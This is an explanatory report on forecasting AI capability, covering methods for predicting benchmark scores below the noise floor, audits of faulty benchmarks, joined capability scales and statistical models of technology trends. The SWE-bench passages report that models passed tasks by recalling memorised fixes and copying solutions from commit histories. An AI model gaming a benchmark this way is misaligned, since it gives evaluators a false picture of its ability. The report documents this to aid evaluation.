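One early remedy was to measure tiny success rates directly. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduced PassUntil, which keeps generating answers to a problem until a fixed number r of them pass. If this takes K attempts, the natural estimate of the success rate is r/K. This gives a measurable score to a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, which an ordinary test would almost certainly score as zero.

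The method needs more computation as the success rate falls. With r = 1, a success rate of 1 in 10,000 requires an average of 10,000 attempts per problem. The researchers set r as low as 1 or 2 to save computation, but the number of attempts before a single success varies widely, so the estimate for any one problem is rough. The method also needs an automatic check of each answer, and it is of little use on multiple-choice tests, where a model can often pass by guessing.

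Lucky guesses may also distort forecasts on open-ended tests. Van Adrichem and colleagues took 64 samples without hints per GSM8K problem from each training run, and the standard forecast still failed. If some of the correct answers at 1% accuracy are lucky guesses, more sampling measures their rate more precisely but doesn't remove them. The researchers also tried including the number of attempts as a second variable in the forecast, which generally worked better than the standard law but worse than their own method.

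### Finetuning the small models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues finetuned small models on examples of a task and plotted their scores against pretraining loss. On both MMLU and GSM8K, the scores were still flat at first and then rose, but finetuning made the rise begin at a higher loss, so it appeared in weaker models. More finetuning data moved the start of the rise to even higher losses. At a given loss, the shift was about the same for models of every size.

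A forecaster can then vary the amount of finetuning data, fit how far each amount moves the starting point, and extrapolate back to zero data. This estimates the loss at which a model without finetuning, given only a few examples in its prompt, should start to beat chance. Du and colleagues could locate that threshold only after some of their models had crossed it. The method needs suitable training examples and many finetuning runs, and it assumes the same relation holds down to zero data. Finetuning on a task may also smooth out irregularities. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made benchmark performance appear more predictable.

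### Giving the model part of the solution

The hinted scaling laws of van Adrichem and colleagues leave the models alone and make the test easier. The researchers vary the strength of a hint, H, where H = 0 is the original test, and use three kinds of hint. In truncation, the model sees the first part of a worked solution. In masking, it sees the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. In logit mixing, a stronger model, called the teacher, influences each token the weaker one writes:

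$$s_H=z_{\text{model}}+H\,z_{\text{teacher}}$$

The vectors z hold each model's raw scores for the possible next tokens, and the combined scores s_H determine the probability of each token. As H grows, the teacher's scores dominate s_H.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint for every model, and a larger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fit one law to both variables:

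$$\mathrm{Acc}(C,H)=\max\big(F,\;b+(a-b)\,\sigma(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)\big)$$

C is the logarithm of compute or of parameter count, and σ is the logistic function. F is the level at which weak models perform, and a and b are the upper and lower limits of the S-curve. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ measure how much scale and hints help, so one unit of hint has the same effect as β₂/β₁ units of scale. After fitting the law, the researchers set H to zero to get the forecast for a larger model.

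The next table shows an imaginary benchmark that follows this law exactly, with β₁ = 2 per tenfold increase in compute, β₂ = 6, limits of 0 and 100%, and no floor.

| Compute (operations) | No hint (%) | H = 0.5 (%) | H = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.2 | 4.7 | 50.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 | 26.9 | 88.1 |
| 10²² | 11.9 | 73.1 | 98.2 |
| 10²³ | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.8 |

Suppose the developer has trained only the first two models and noise hides any score below 2%, so the scores without a hint are useless. The developer can still estimate the effect of compute from the rise in the next column (4.7% to 26.9%) and the effect of the hint from the difference between the two hinted columns. Combining these effects predicts the 50% score at 10²³ operations without a hint.

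On GSM8K, the researchers used logit mixing. The teacher was the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, with the solution included in its prompt. A law fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted the result of the 10²³-operation model to within 3 points. Across nine choices of which models to include in the fit, the mean error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6. The mean error rose to 10.2 points when the researchers used one random seed per budget instead of averaging over several.

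They also tested masking and truncation on families of released models, using AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Over all the forecasts, including those for Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In the most extreme case, the standard law's forecast from two small Qwen2.5 models was almost 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

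The main comparison leaves out families in which every model already scored above zero, and the standard law might do better on those. The masking and truncation forecasts also benefit from being averaged together. When extrapolating more than tenfold on Delphi, masking alone predicted too little and truncation alone too much, so averaging partly cancelled their errors.

### What a useful hint requires

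A hint has to make use of whatever skill the model already has. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered simply giving the model the right answer with probability H. Accuracy then becomes

$$\mathrm{Acc}(M,H)=H+(1-H)\,\mathrm{Acc}(M,0)$$

where M is the model. Two models that both score zero without help now have identical scores at every hint level, however different their abilities, and the hinted scores can't improve the forecast. A partial solution is different, since a better model can do more with it.

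Truncation and masking need a reliable worked solution to every problem, and logit mixing needs a stronger teacher model that uses the same tokens. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers generated solutions with leading Claude and GPT models, kept those that reached the official answer, and had a model remove that answer. They could use only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because the stronger models had to solve them first. The researchers were therefore forecasting how weaker models would perform on problems that stronger models had already solved. A frontier developer would need solutions written by people or a benchmark that includes solutions, as GSM8K does.

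In the same study, a two-stage forecast fitted only to small Delphi models predicted almost zero accuracy on GSM8K, which was 16 to 24 points too low. Adding eleven stronger models from other developers corrected the curve from loss to accuracy, but errors in the predicted loss still made the forecast inaccurate because the target was near the steep part of that curve. A developer building the strongest model so far wouldn't have stronger models to add.

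### Learning the curves from other training runs

NeuNeu, the neural network Hu and colleagues used to test token-level losses, is also an attempt to forecast without choosing a formula. They trained its 19.5 million parameters on about 9,500 accuracy curves, which came from evaluating 144 DataDecide training runs on 66 tasks. For a new run, it receives the scores from the first 20% of training, the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of text, and the amount of further compute. It then predicts a range of future scores, and the curve does not have to rise or follow an S shape.

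NeuNeu's mean error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic law fitted separately to each task. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic law the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, but only NeuNeu had the early scores of the run being predicted. About 90% of the improvement remained when the researchers withheld all the token probabilities, so most of the gain came from the early scores and the flexible method. Early scores alone weren't enough, because a general-purpose curve forecaster that also received them did only about as well as the logistic law.

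NeuNeu also did well on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and on a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The logistic law's error was about four times as large on these runs as on new seeds of familiar runs. When the researchers withheld 13 tasks during training, NeuNeu predicted them about as well as the rest. Its uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate, since its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual scores.

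NeuNeu extrapolates only a short distance, however. Predicting the end of a run from its first fifth is a fivefold extrapolation in compute, whereas the hinted forecast for GSM8K covered a thousandfold. The developer must also have already started training the model. Hu and colleagues studied only classification tasks, so NeuNeu's accuracy on tests that require long written solutions is unknown.

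### Comparing designs without a score forecast

Models trained on the same data tend to score alike at equal loss, so *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that a developer can choose between two architectures by comparing how much compute each needs to reach a given loss, even if nobody can predict their benchmark scores. These comparisons take far less compute with small models, since one run at a billion parameters uses as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

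The choice of design can still depend on the fitted irreducible loss. The paper compares two positions for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal values in a stable range. Fits that gave each design its own irreducible loss predicted that one would eventually overtake the other, but fits with a shared irreducible loss predicted that it would stay behind. The researchers therefore prefer to compare designs at scales close to those they measured, and to check how hard each design is to tune.

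This shortcut fails when the training data changes, because equal loss no longer implies equal ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* says that small experiments then have limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes, since there are no reliable scaling laws for benchmarks. Even with fixed data, equal loss may not imply equal ability. Patel and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on downstream tasks.

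Patel and colleagues rank models on graduate-level science and olympiad programming by how they process expert solutions, which takes a single pass through the text and no generated answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that hints can also help. For seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, one attempt per problem with a hint ranked the models about as accurately as five attempts without one. Ranking by the models' loss on the reference solutions worked less well on AIME and was no better than chance on Humanity's Last Exam, so not every measure based on reference solutions ranks models well.

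### Can any of these methods see a plateau coming?

Three of the remedies can detect a coming rise while ordinary scores are still near zero, but none has been shown to detect a coming plateau.

| Method | Rise from below the noise floor | Coming plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Yes, if successes are more than luck | No |
| Finetuning | Yes, on MMLU and GSM8K | No |
| Hints | Yes, over a thousandfold in compute on GSM8K | No |
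| NeuNeu | Not shown | Possible within one training run, but not tested separately |
| Comparing losses | No, it gives no score | No |

The first three methods recover information from the lower end of the S-curve, which reveals little about the ceiling. The hinted law includes an upper limit, a, but with logit mixing that limit is the teacher's accuracy. A worked solution can also hide a real ceiling. If the official answer to a question is wrong and the reference solution leads to it, a hinted model may score a point that an unaided one would miss. The hinted law also assumes that each tenfold increase in compute helps as much as the last, so if those gains began to shrink, the forecast would be too high.

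NeuNeu has a better chance because some of the curves it learned from flatten or decline, so it could recognise a similar pattern early in a new run. However, Hu and colleagues report average errors, not how often the network predicted a flattening before it happened. NeuNeu's training data also has no examples of one generation of frontier models failing to improve on the last.

Giving models partial solutions as hints may be more useful for checking a suspected stall than for forecasting one. If two successive models both score zero on a hard benchmark but the newer one does clearly better with the same hints, its ability is still growing. If the hinted scores are also flat, and well below their maximum, the developer has a reason to check the training run and the method before attributing the stall to the test's difficulty.

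## How can an exhausted benchmark be told from a stalled model?

A score can also flatten near the top of a test, where hints don't help and a better model has little left to gain. This saturation can set in well below 100% because some questions are faulty. The answer key may be wrong, or the question may leave out something the grader requires. The effective ceiling is the score a perfectly capable model would get under the existing grading. If such a model would be marked wrong on 10% of the questions because of faults, the effective ceiling is 90%, and a model that scores 88% is only two points below it.

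### Audits of three benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. The model reads a problem description and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown.

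OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that gives the function any other name fails.

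If the other 418 tasks are sound, the effective ceiling is about 84%, three points above the best score. But a model can exceed this ceiling if it has memorized the original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled which version of the software had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI also used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three reproduced parts of the original fixes or descriptions.

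Memorization of this kind makes the headline score hard to interpret. If a model solves 400 tasks and all of them are sound, it has solved 96% of the benchmark's sound tasks. If 31 of those 400 are faulty, it has solved 88% of the sound tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

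Subtracting those shares from 100% gives a ceiling of 66 to 73%, which the best model had already passed. Some faults help the model, because a test that checks too little accepts incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Leaving those tasks out of the subtraction raises the ceiling to about 75 to 77%, still below the best model's 80.3%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks with unfair tests or descriptions, unless the reviewers were too severe. They may have done so by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

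FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, had errors on a similar scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors, and that 135 were corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338.

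Epoch removed 7 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, and corrected another 12. If a capable model was marked wrong on all 19, the highest score it could have reached on the old set was 62%. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a marketing agency's blog, gives the leading Tier 4 score on the corrected set as 88% and says that scores rose across all models while the rankings stayed broadly the same. Anyone who plots old scores up to May and new ones from June will therefore see a jump caused by the corrections, not by any change in the models.

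### How common is saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks, using the five best scores on each leaderboard. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models can't be told apart statistically and their scores are close to the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated. For a test with n questions, where s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth best, their index is

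$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

R compares the gap between the models with the noise in that gap. The usual formula for the noise divides by n, but the researchers used √n so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. An index near 1 means the top scores are close together.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). That count is less firm than it seems because it depends on the choice of √n, which matters more than the cutoff. On a 400-question test with top scores of 90% and 86%, the index is 0.86 with √n but would be 0.05 with the ordinary n. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to n across their data, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar (correlation 0.92), but only 18% of them kept the same label.

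The index also can't separate an exhausted test from stalled models, because the researchers use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. If the same 400-question test had top scores of 30% and 26%, the index would be 0.92, higher than in the first case, even though the best model would have missed 70% of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that bunching at a low level is stagnation, and that a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

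Their findings about the causes of saturation are mostly modest. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those older than five, but the trend was not statistically significant. Tests built by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because a larger n raises R by definition. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that privacy doesn't help.

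### Why a point is worth more near the top

Even on a faultless test, gains in percentage points shrink as scores approach 100%. A model that goes from 90% to 95% has halved its errors, while one that goes from 50% to 55% has removed a tenth of them. The log-odds of a score p put the two on a more comparable footing:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Going from 90% to 95% raises the odds of a right answer from 9:1 to 19:1, a gain of 0.75 in log-odds. Going from 50% to 55% gains only 0.20. Suppose each generation of models gains exactly 0.75 on the questions that are sound. The scores still flatten:

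| Generation | Log-odds on sound questions | Score if all are sound (%) | Score if 16% are faulty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 67.9 | 57.1 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 81.8 | 68.7 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 90.5 | 76.0 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 95.3 | 80.0 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 97.7 | 82.1 |

In the last column, the first step brings 15 points and the last brings 2, for the same improvement.

Converting scores to log-odds requires knowing the benchmark's ceiling. On SWE-bench Verified, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 in log-odds if the ceiling is 100%. If models can't solve any of the faulty tasks, the ceiling is 83.6% and the same rise is a gain of 1.25. Progress that looked slow over that half-year could therefore have been fast, though memorised fixes make the larger figure doubtful too.

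Converting scores to log-odds also magnifies the noise near the ceiling. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.09 at a score of 50%, 0.20 at 95% and 0.45 at 99%. At 99% only five errors remain, so changing the scale can't recover much information.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Since each test is informative only over part of the range, a forecaster who wants a long series has to link several. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with one equation:

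$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

σ is again the logistic function, C is the capability of model m, and D is the difficulty of benchmark b, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope α is large if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, so that scores rise quickly over a short range. Taking log-odds of both sides gives α(C − D), a straight line in capability for every benchmark.

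Two tests can be linked through models that have scores on both. Epoch AI publishes scores on three mathematics tests that illustrate this. GSM8K is the easiest, OTIS Mock AIME imitates the AIME competition, and the FrontierMath scores are for Tiers 1–3 before the correction. The second column is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch calculates with the same equation.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K (%) | OTIS Mock AIME (%) | FrontierMath (%) |
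|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70 | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92 | 1 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 126.1 | 91 | 7 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking) | 139.2 | – | 58 | 3 |
| o3 (high) | 144.3 | – | 84 | 10 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 149.6 | – | 91 | 27 |

GSM8K was nearly exhausted while scores on the competition test were still at the floor. By the time GPT-5 reached 91% on the competition test, FrontierMath still had plenty of room for improvement. GPT-5 led o3 by 17 points on FrontierMath and by 7 on the competition test.

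The original fit used 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. The researchers dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then used least squares to adjust all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, bringing the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. Adding a constant to every C and D doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving the common-sense benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

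The ECI rescales the result to more convenient numbers. Epoch AI lists the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at exactly 150, so these two evidently anchor the scale. The index has no meaningful zero, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. The fit doesn't use the models' dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

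The equation assumes that a single number describes a model, which is only roughly true. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny coding model, has a lower ECI than Llama 2-7B (84.5 versus 98.4) but scores higher on GSM8K (35% versus 17%). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and that several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test with images. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation still explained 81% of the variation on average.

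It also assumes that every benchmark runs from 0 to 100%. If a test's effective ceiling is 84%, the equation treats a score of 84% as a real shortfall. With a slope of 1, no model can then appear to be more than 1.7 units above the test's difficulty. Unless enough harder tests show further progress, the joined scale will plateau too. The newest benchmarks have few scores above the floor, and the researchers think the fit overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

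### Do the units mean anything?

There is a deeper objection to any such scale. A claim that progress is linear, or that it is accelerating, needs units that stay the same size along the whole range, as degrees Celsius do. Benchmark scores put models in order, but the size of the gaps on a joined scale comes from the choice of the logistic curve. Replacing C with θ = e^C and D with δ = e^D turns the equation into

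$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{\theta_m^{\alpha_b}}{\theta_m^{\alpha_b}+\delta_b^{\alpha_b}}$$

This version predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could favour either version. Yet if C rises in a straight line, θ rises exponentially. The time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes half the time, behaves similarly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that it increases roughly fortyfold with each unit of C. The same models therefore trace a line on one graph and an exponential on the other, and there may be no answer to which is the true shape of "capability".

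The choice of benchmarks can also distort the joined scale. People design new benchmarks to separate existing models, and often concentrate on what the newest models do well. If the joined scale gives more weight to mathematics and coding just as developers start training for them, an acceleration such as the one Epoch reports for 2024 could come partly from the change of tests. The slope parameters would correct for newer tests being more sensitive only if all the benchmarks follow the same S-curve.

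Much of this objection is right. Calling a bend in the ECI an acceleration of intelligence adds an assumption that the data don't support. But the objection doesn't affect how models rank. If a new model is no better than the old one, it is no better on any scale that preserves their order, so deciding whether a model has stalled doesn't require equal units.

In the equation, raising C by one unit multiplies the odds of success on benchmark b by e^α. A forecaster can extend a straight-line trend in the ECI, convert it to expected scores on named tests, and check whether later models achieve them. Later results can show such a forecast to be wrong, and using the scale this way doesn't require believing that ability really comes in units. When a decision depends on the size of a gain, it's usually better to state the gain in something people already count, such as errors per hundred tasks,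 hours of work or cost.

### Checking a flat score

The simplest check is a harder test of the same skill. If two models tie at 95% on one test and score 20% and 40% on a harder one, the first test was exhausted. The harder test needs sound questions that at least one of the models can answer, or both may score near zero and the test won't separate them either. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem for each system. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. A tie between models at that level would be weak evidence that they are equally capable, though the test isn't hopelessly hard, since Epoch AI has since listed 17 of the problems as solved, with or without AI.

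If the harder test shows no gain either, the next step is to audit the remaining errors on the old one. Suppose the best model fails 95 of 500 tasks and reviewers find that 80 of those failures come from faulty tasks. Only about 15 real failures are left, so the flat score is uninformative. If only 10 come from faulty tasks, the new model had room to improve and didn't. The audit should also include a sample of passes, because models can score points through weak tests or memorized answers, as in the SWE-bench cases. Rescoring the old and new models on only the sound tasks then gives a fairer comparison than subtracting an estimated ceiling.

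A joined scale helps when several tests disagree. The forecaster can fit it twice, once with every benchmark and once without the saturated or faulty ones. If the new model's lead over the old one appears only in the second fit, the excluded tests were obscuring it. If neither fit shows a lead, and the remaining tests have plenty of sound questions that both models get wrong, the model has probably stalled, at least in the skills those tests cover.

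## How far can a technology stray from its trend by chance?

Even on a sound test, a new model can fall below the trend by chance. Before calling a shortfall a plateau, a forecaster needs to know how far results usually stray from a trend that hasn't changed. The AI record is too short to show this, but cost records for many older technologies go back decades. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond worked out how large forecast errors should be and checked this against data on 53 technologies.

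### Moore's law as a random walk

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, a technology's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year, so the logarithm of the cost falls in a straight line. Researchers have usually fitted that line by regression on time:

$$y_t=y_0+\mu t+e_t$$

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (negative if the technology is improving), and e_t is random noise, drawn independently each year. Under this model a bad year has no lasting effect, so the next year's cost should be back near the trend line.

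Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t$$

Each year now starts from the previous year's cost, so the shock n_t, which has standard deviation K, carries over into the next. If a shortage of materials makes a product 10% more expensive than expected, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%. The product keeps getting cheaper at the old rate, but its cost does not tend to return to the old trend line.

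The regression and random-walk models can give very different forecasts for the next year. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted a regression line to the cost of solar electricity, which had risen in the years just before the forecast. Their forecast begins with a sudden drop because the line ran well below the latest cost, where a random-walk forecast would have started. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk was more accurate on average for a similar set of technologies, especially at short range.

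### How large a miss to expect

To use the random walk, a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m year-to-year changes, which takes m + 1 years of data. The estimate is the average change, so it depends only on the first and last costs in the window. The forecast for τ years ahead adds τ times this drift to the latest value, and its error has two parts:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{y_t-y_{t-m}}{m},\qquad \mathcal{E}=\tau(\mu-\hat\mu)+\sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau}n_i$$

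The forecast error has two parts. The first is the sum of τ future shocks, each with variance K². If the shocks are independent, the sum has variance τK². The second part comes from the error in the estimated drift. The drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ raises this to τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the total variance is K²(τ + τ²/m).

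The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes, and will sometimes get a value that is too low. Dividing the error by an estimated standard deviation gives a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal curve and a variance of (m − 1)/(m − 3). The expected squared error S, in units of the estimated noise variance, is therefore

$$S=\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)\times\frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

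for m greater than 3. With six past changes and a forecast four years ahead, S is (4 + 16/6) × 5/3, or about 11.1. A typical miss is the square root of that, 3.3 times one year's noise. Unlimited past data would lower it only to 2, because the four future shocks would remain.

Real shocks also tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\mu+v_t+\theta v_{t-1}$$

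If θ is positive, a bad year makes another bad year more likely, so chance alone produces streaks that look like a change of trend. One possible cause is simply that many of the published costs are averages over a year, and averaging a random walk in this way creates such a correlation. If g stands for τ + τ²/m, the expected squared error becomes

$$S=\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left[g+\frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}\,g-1\right)\right]$$

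Setting θ to 0.63, the value that best matched their data, raises the figure in the example from 11.1 to about 18 and the typical miss from 3.3 to 4.2. The formula is only approximate for so few data points.

### Testing the formula on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what followed. They did this from every possible year, using six years of data each time (m = 5) and looking up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The technologies included transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, many industrial chemicals, and milk.

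Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year and milk costs by 2%, so their raw errors aren't comparable. If the theory is right, the errors should all follow the same Student t distribution once each is divided by the technology's own estimated noise and by the growth in error expected for that forecast distance. With θ = 0.63 they followed it closely, and the average squared error grew with forecast distance much as predicted over the whole 20 years. The squared errors predicted with θ = 0 were about half as large as the actual ones.

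This is an impressive result for such a simple model, though the agreement is partly due to Farmer and Lafond choosing θ to match the size of the errors. When they measured the autocorrelation directly in each series, the average was only 0.25, which was inconsistent with the distribution of errors. The gap may arise because θ is poorly estimated in such short series, as they warn, or because some technologies really did change trend. Farmer and Lafond see several clear breaks in their data but did not model them, so the breaks contribute to the errors too. The resulting error range therefore shows how far technologies have strayed from forecasts for any reason, not just by chance. A shortfall inside this range is ordinary, but the trend may still have changed.

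The range may also be too narrow for judging plateaus. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the full period wasn't statistically significant. The dropped technologies could have included one that improved for a few years and then stopped, and a forecaster at the time wouldn't have known to leave it out. Among the technologies that remained, progress tended to be slower than forecast when the forecast looked more than 11 years ahead, although few series are long enough to test this.

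Forecasts became more accurate as the window grew from 4 past changes to 16, by about the amount expected if the drift stays constant. For these technologies, discarding older data on the suspicion that the trend had recently changed would usually have made the forecast worse.

### When a shortfall is no evidence of a plateau

Suppose the cost of a technology has been falling by about 10% a year. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had noisier yearly changes, and their fitted line gives a yearly noise K of roughly 0.10 for this rate of improvement. A forecaster who estimated the trend from six past yearly changes then sees the cost stay flat for four years. The forecast was a fall of 0.40 in the logarithm of cost, so the shortfall is four times K. Even if the shocks are independent, a typical forecast error over four years is 3.3 times K, and the 95% range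 extends to 6.6 times K. Four years without progress are therefore compatible with the old trend, and the cost would have to rise by about 30% to leave the range. With 33 past changes, the range narrows to 4.3 times K, which still just includes four flat years.

Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year, with yearly noise of 0.15. From 33 past changes, they estimated a probability of about 5% that the 2030 price would be at or above the 2013 price, so even 17 years without net progress would have been only barely surprising.

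Transistors had five times the drift of solar panels but only 1.6 times the noise. By the same formula, a single year without a fall in transistor costs would miss the forecast by about two standard errors. How soon a forecaster can recognise a halt depends on the size of the drift relative to the noise.

A straight-line regression would flag a departure from the trend much earlier. The next table gives the typical forecast error, in multiples of one year's noise, for a forecaster with six past changes. The last column shows roughly what the usual regression formula would give if costs followed a random walk with independent shocks.

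| Years ahead | Random walk, independent shocks | Random walk, θ = 0.63 | Reported by a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 2.3 |

The regression understates the error. It assumes that shocks disappear after a year, so its error estimate grows only because the slope is uncertain. It also measures the noise by the scatter around the fitted line, but the line tilts to follow the random walk, which reduces the scatter. At four years, a typical miss is nearly two of the regression's standard errors.

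### Progress per year or per unit of effort

Moore's law makes progress depend on the calendar. An older rule, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, makes it depend on experience. Each doubling of the total number of units ever produced lowers the cost by the same percentage:

$$y=y_0+\omega x$$

where x is the logarithm of cumulative production and ω is negative. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate ω at −0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling cut the price by about 23%.

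Nagy and colleagues compared six such rules by hindcasting on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law did nearly as well, but the differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between rules. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast badly, which is typical of a model with too many parameters. Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with a random-walk version of each law. Wright's law was again only slightly better, even though they gave it the true future production, which a real forecaster would not know.

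The economist Devendra Sahal had explained the similarity in 1979. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, then Wright's law implies that costs fall at a steady rate too:

$$\mu=\omega r$$

For solar panels, ω = −0.38 and r = 0.318, and their product matches the measured drift of −0.121. Production usually grows roughly exponentially, and cumulative production is smoother than the yearly figures. So the two laws make nearly the same forecasts, with nearly the same errors, and past data can't show which is right.

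Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. Suppose the growth rate of cumulative solar production halves, from 0.318 to 0.159 a year. Under Wright's law, the price then falls by about 6% a year instead of 11%, and after ten years it is 83% above the Moore's law forecast. Progress has clearly slowed on a graph of price against date, but every point is still on the old line when price is plotted against cumulative production, because each doubling of production still cuts the price by 23%, though doublings take longer.

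This assumes that production causes the fall in cost. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this, and lower costs could also be partly causing the rise in production, since cheaper products sell more. If time were the cause instead, the price would keep falling by 11% a year, and the graph against production would show progress speeding up. A graph plotted against the wrong variable therefore shows a break that is absent from the other graph.

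### Date or compute for AI

For AI, release date corresponds to time in Moore's law, and training compute corresponds roughly to cumulative production in Wright's law. The second match is inexact because cumulative production covers the whole industry's history, while training compute usually refers to one model. But if the field's total compute grows exponentially, it grows at the same rate as the compute of the latest models, so a graph on logarithmic axes has the same slope with either measure.

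Sahal's argument also applies here. As long as developers multiply their compute by about the same factor each year, a trend in date and a trend in compute will fit about equally well. The two are easier to tell apart when the growth of compute changes, as in the step from 70-fold to tenfold increases that gwern considered for 2024. If results then fall below the compute trend as well as the date trend, slower growth in compute can't be the whole explanation.

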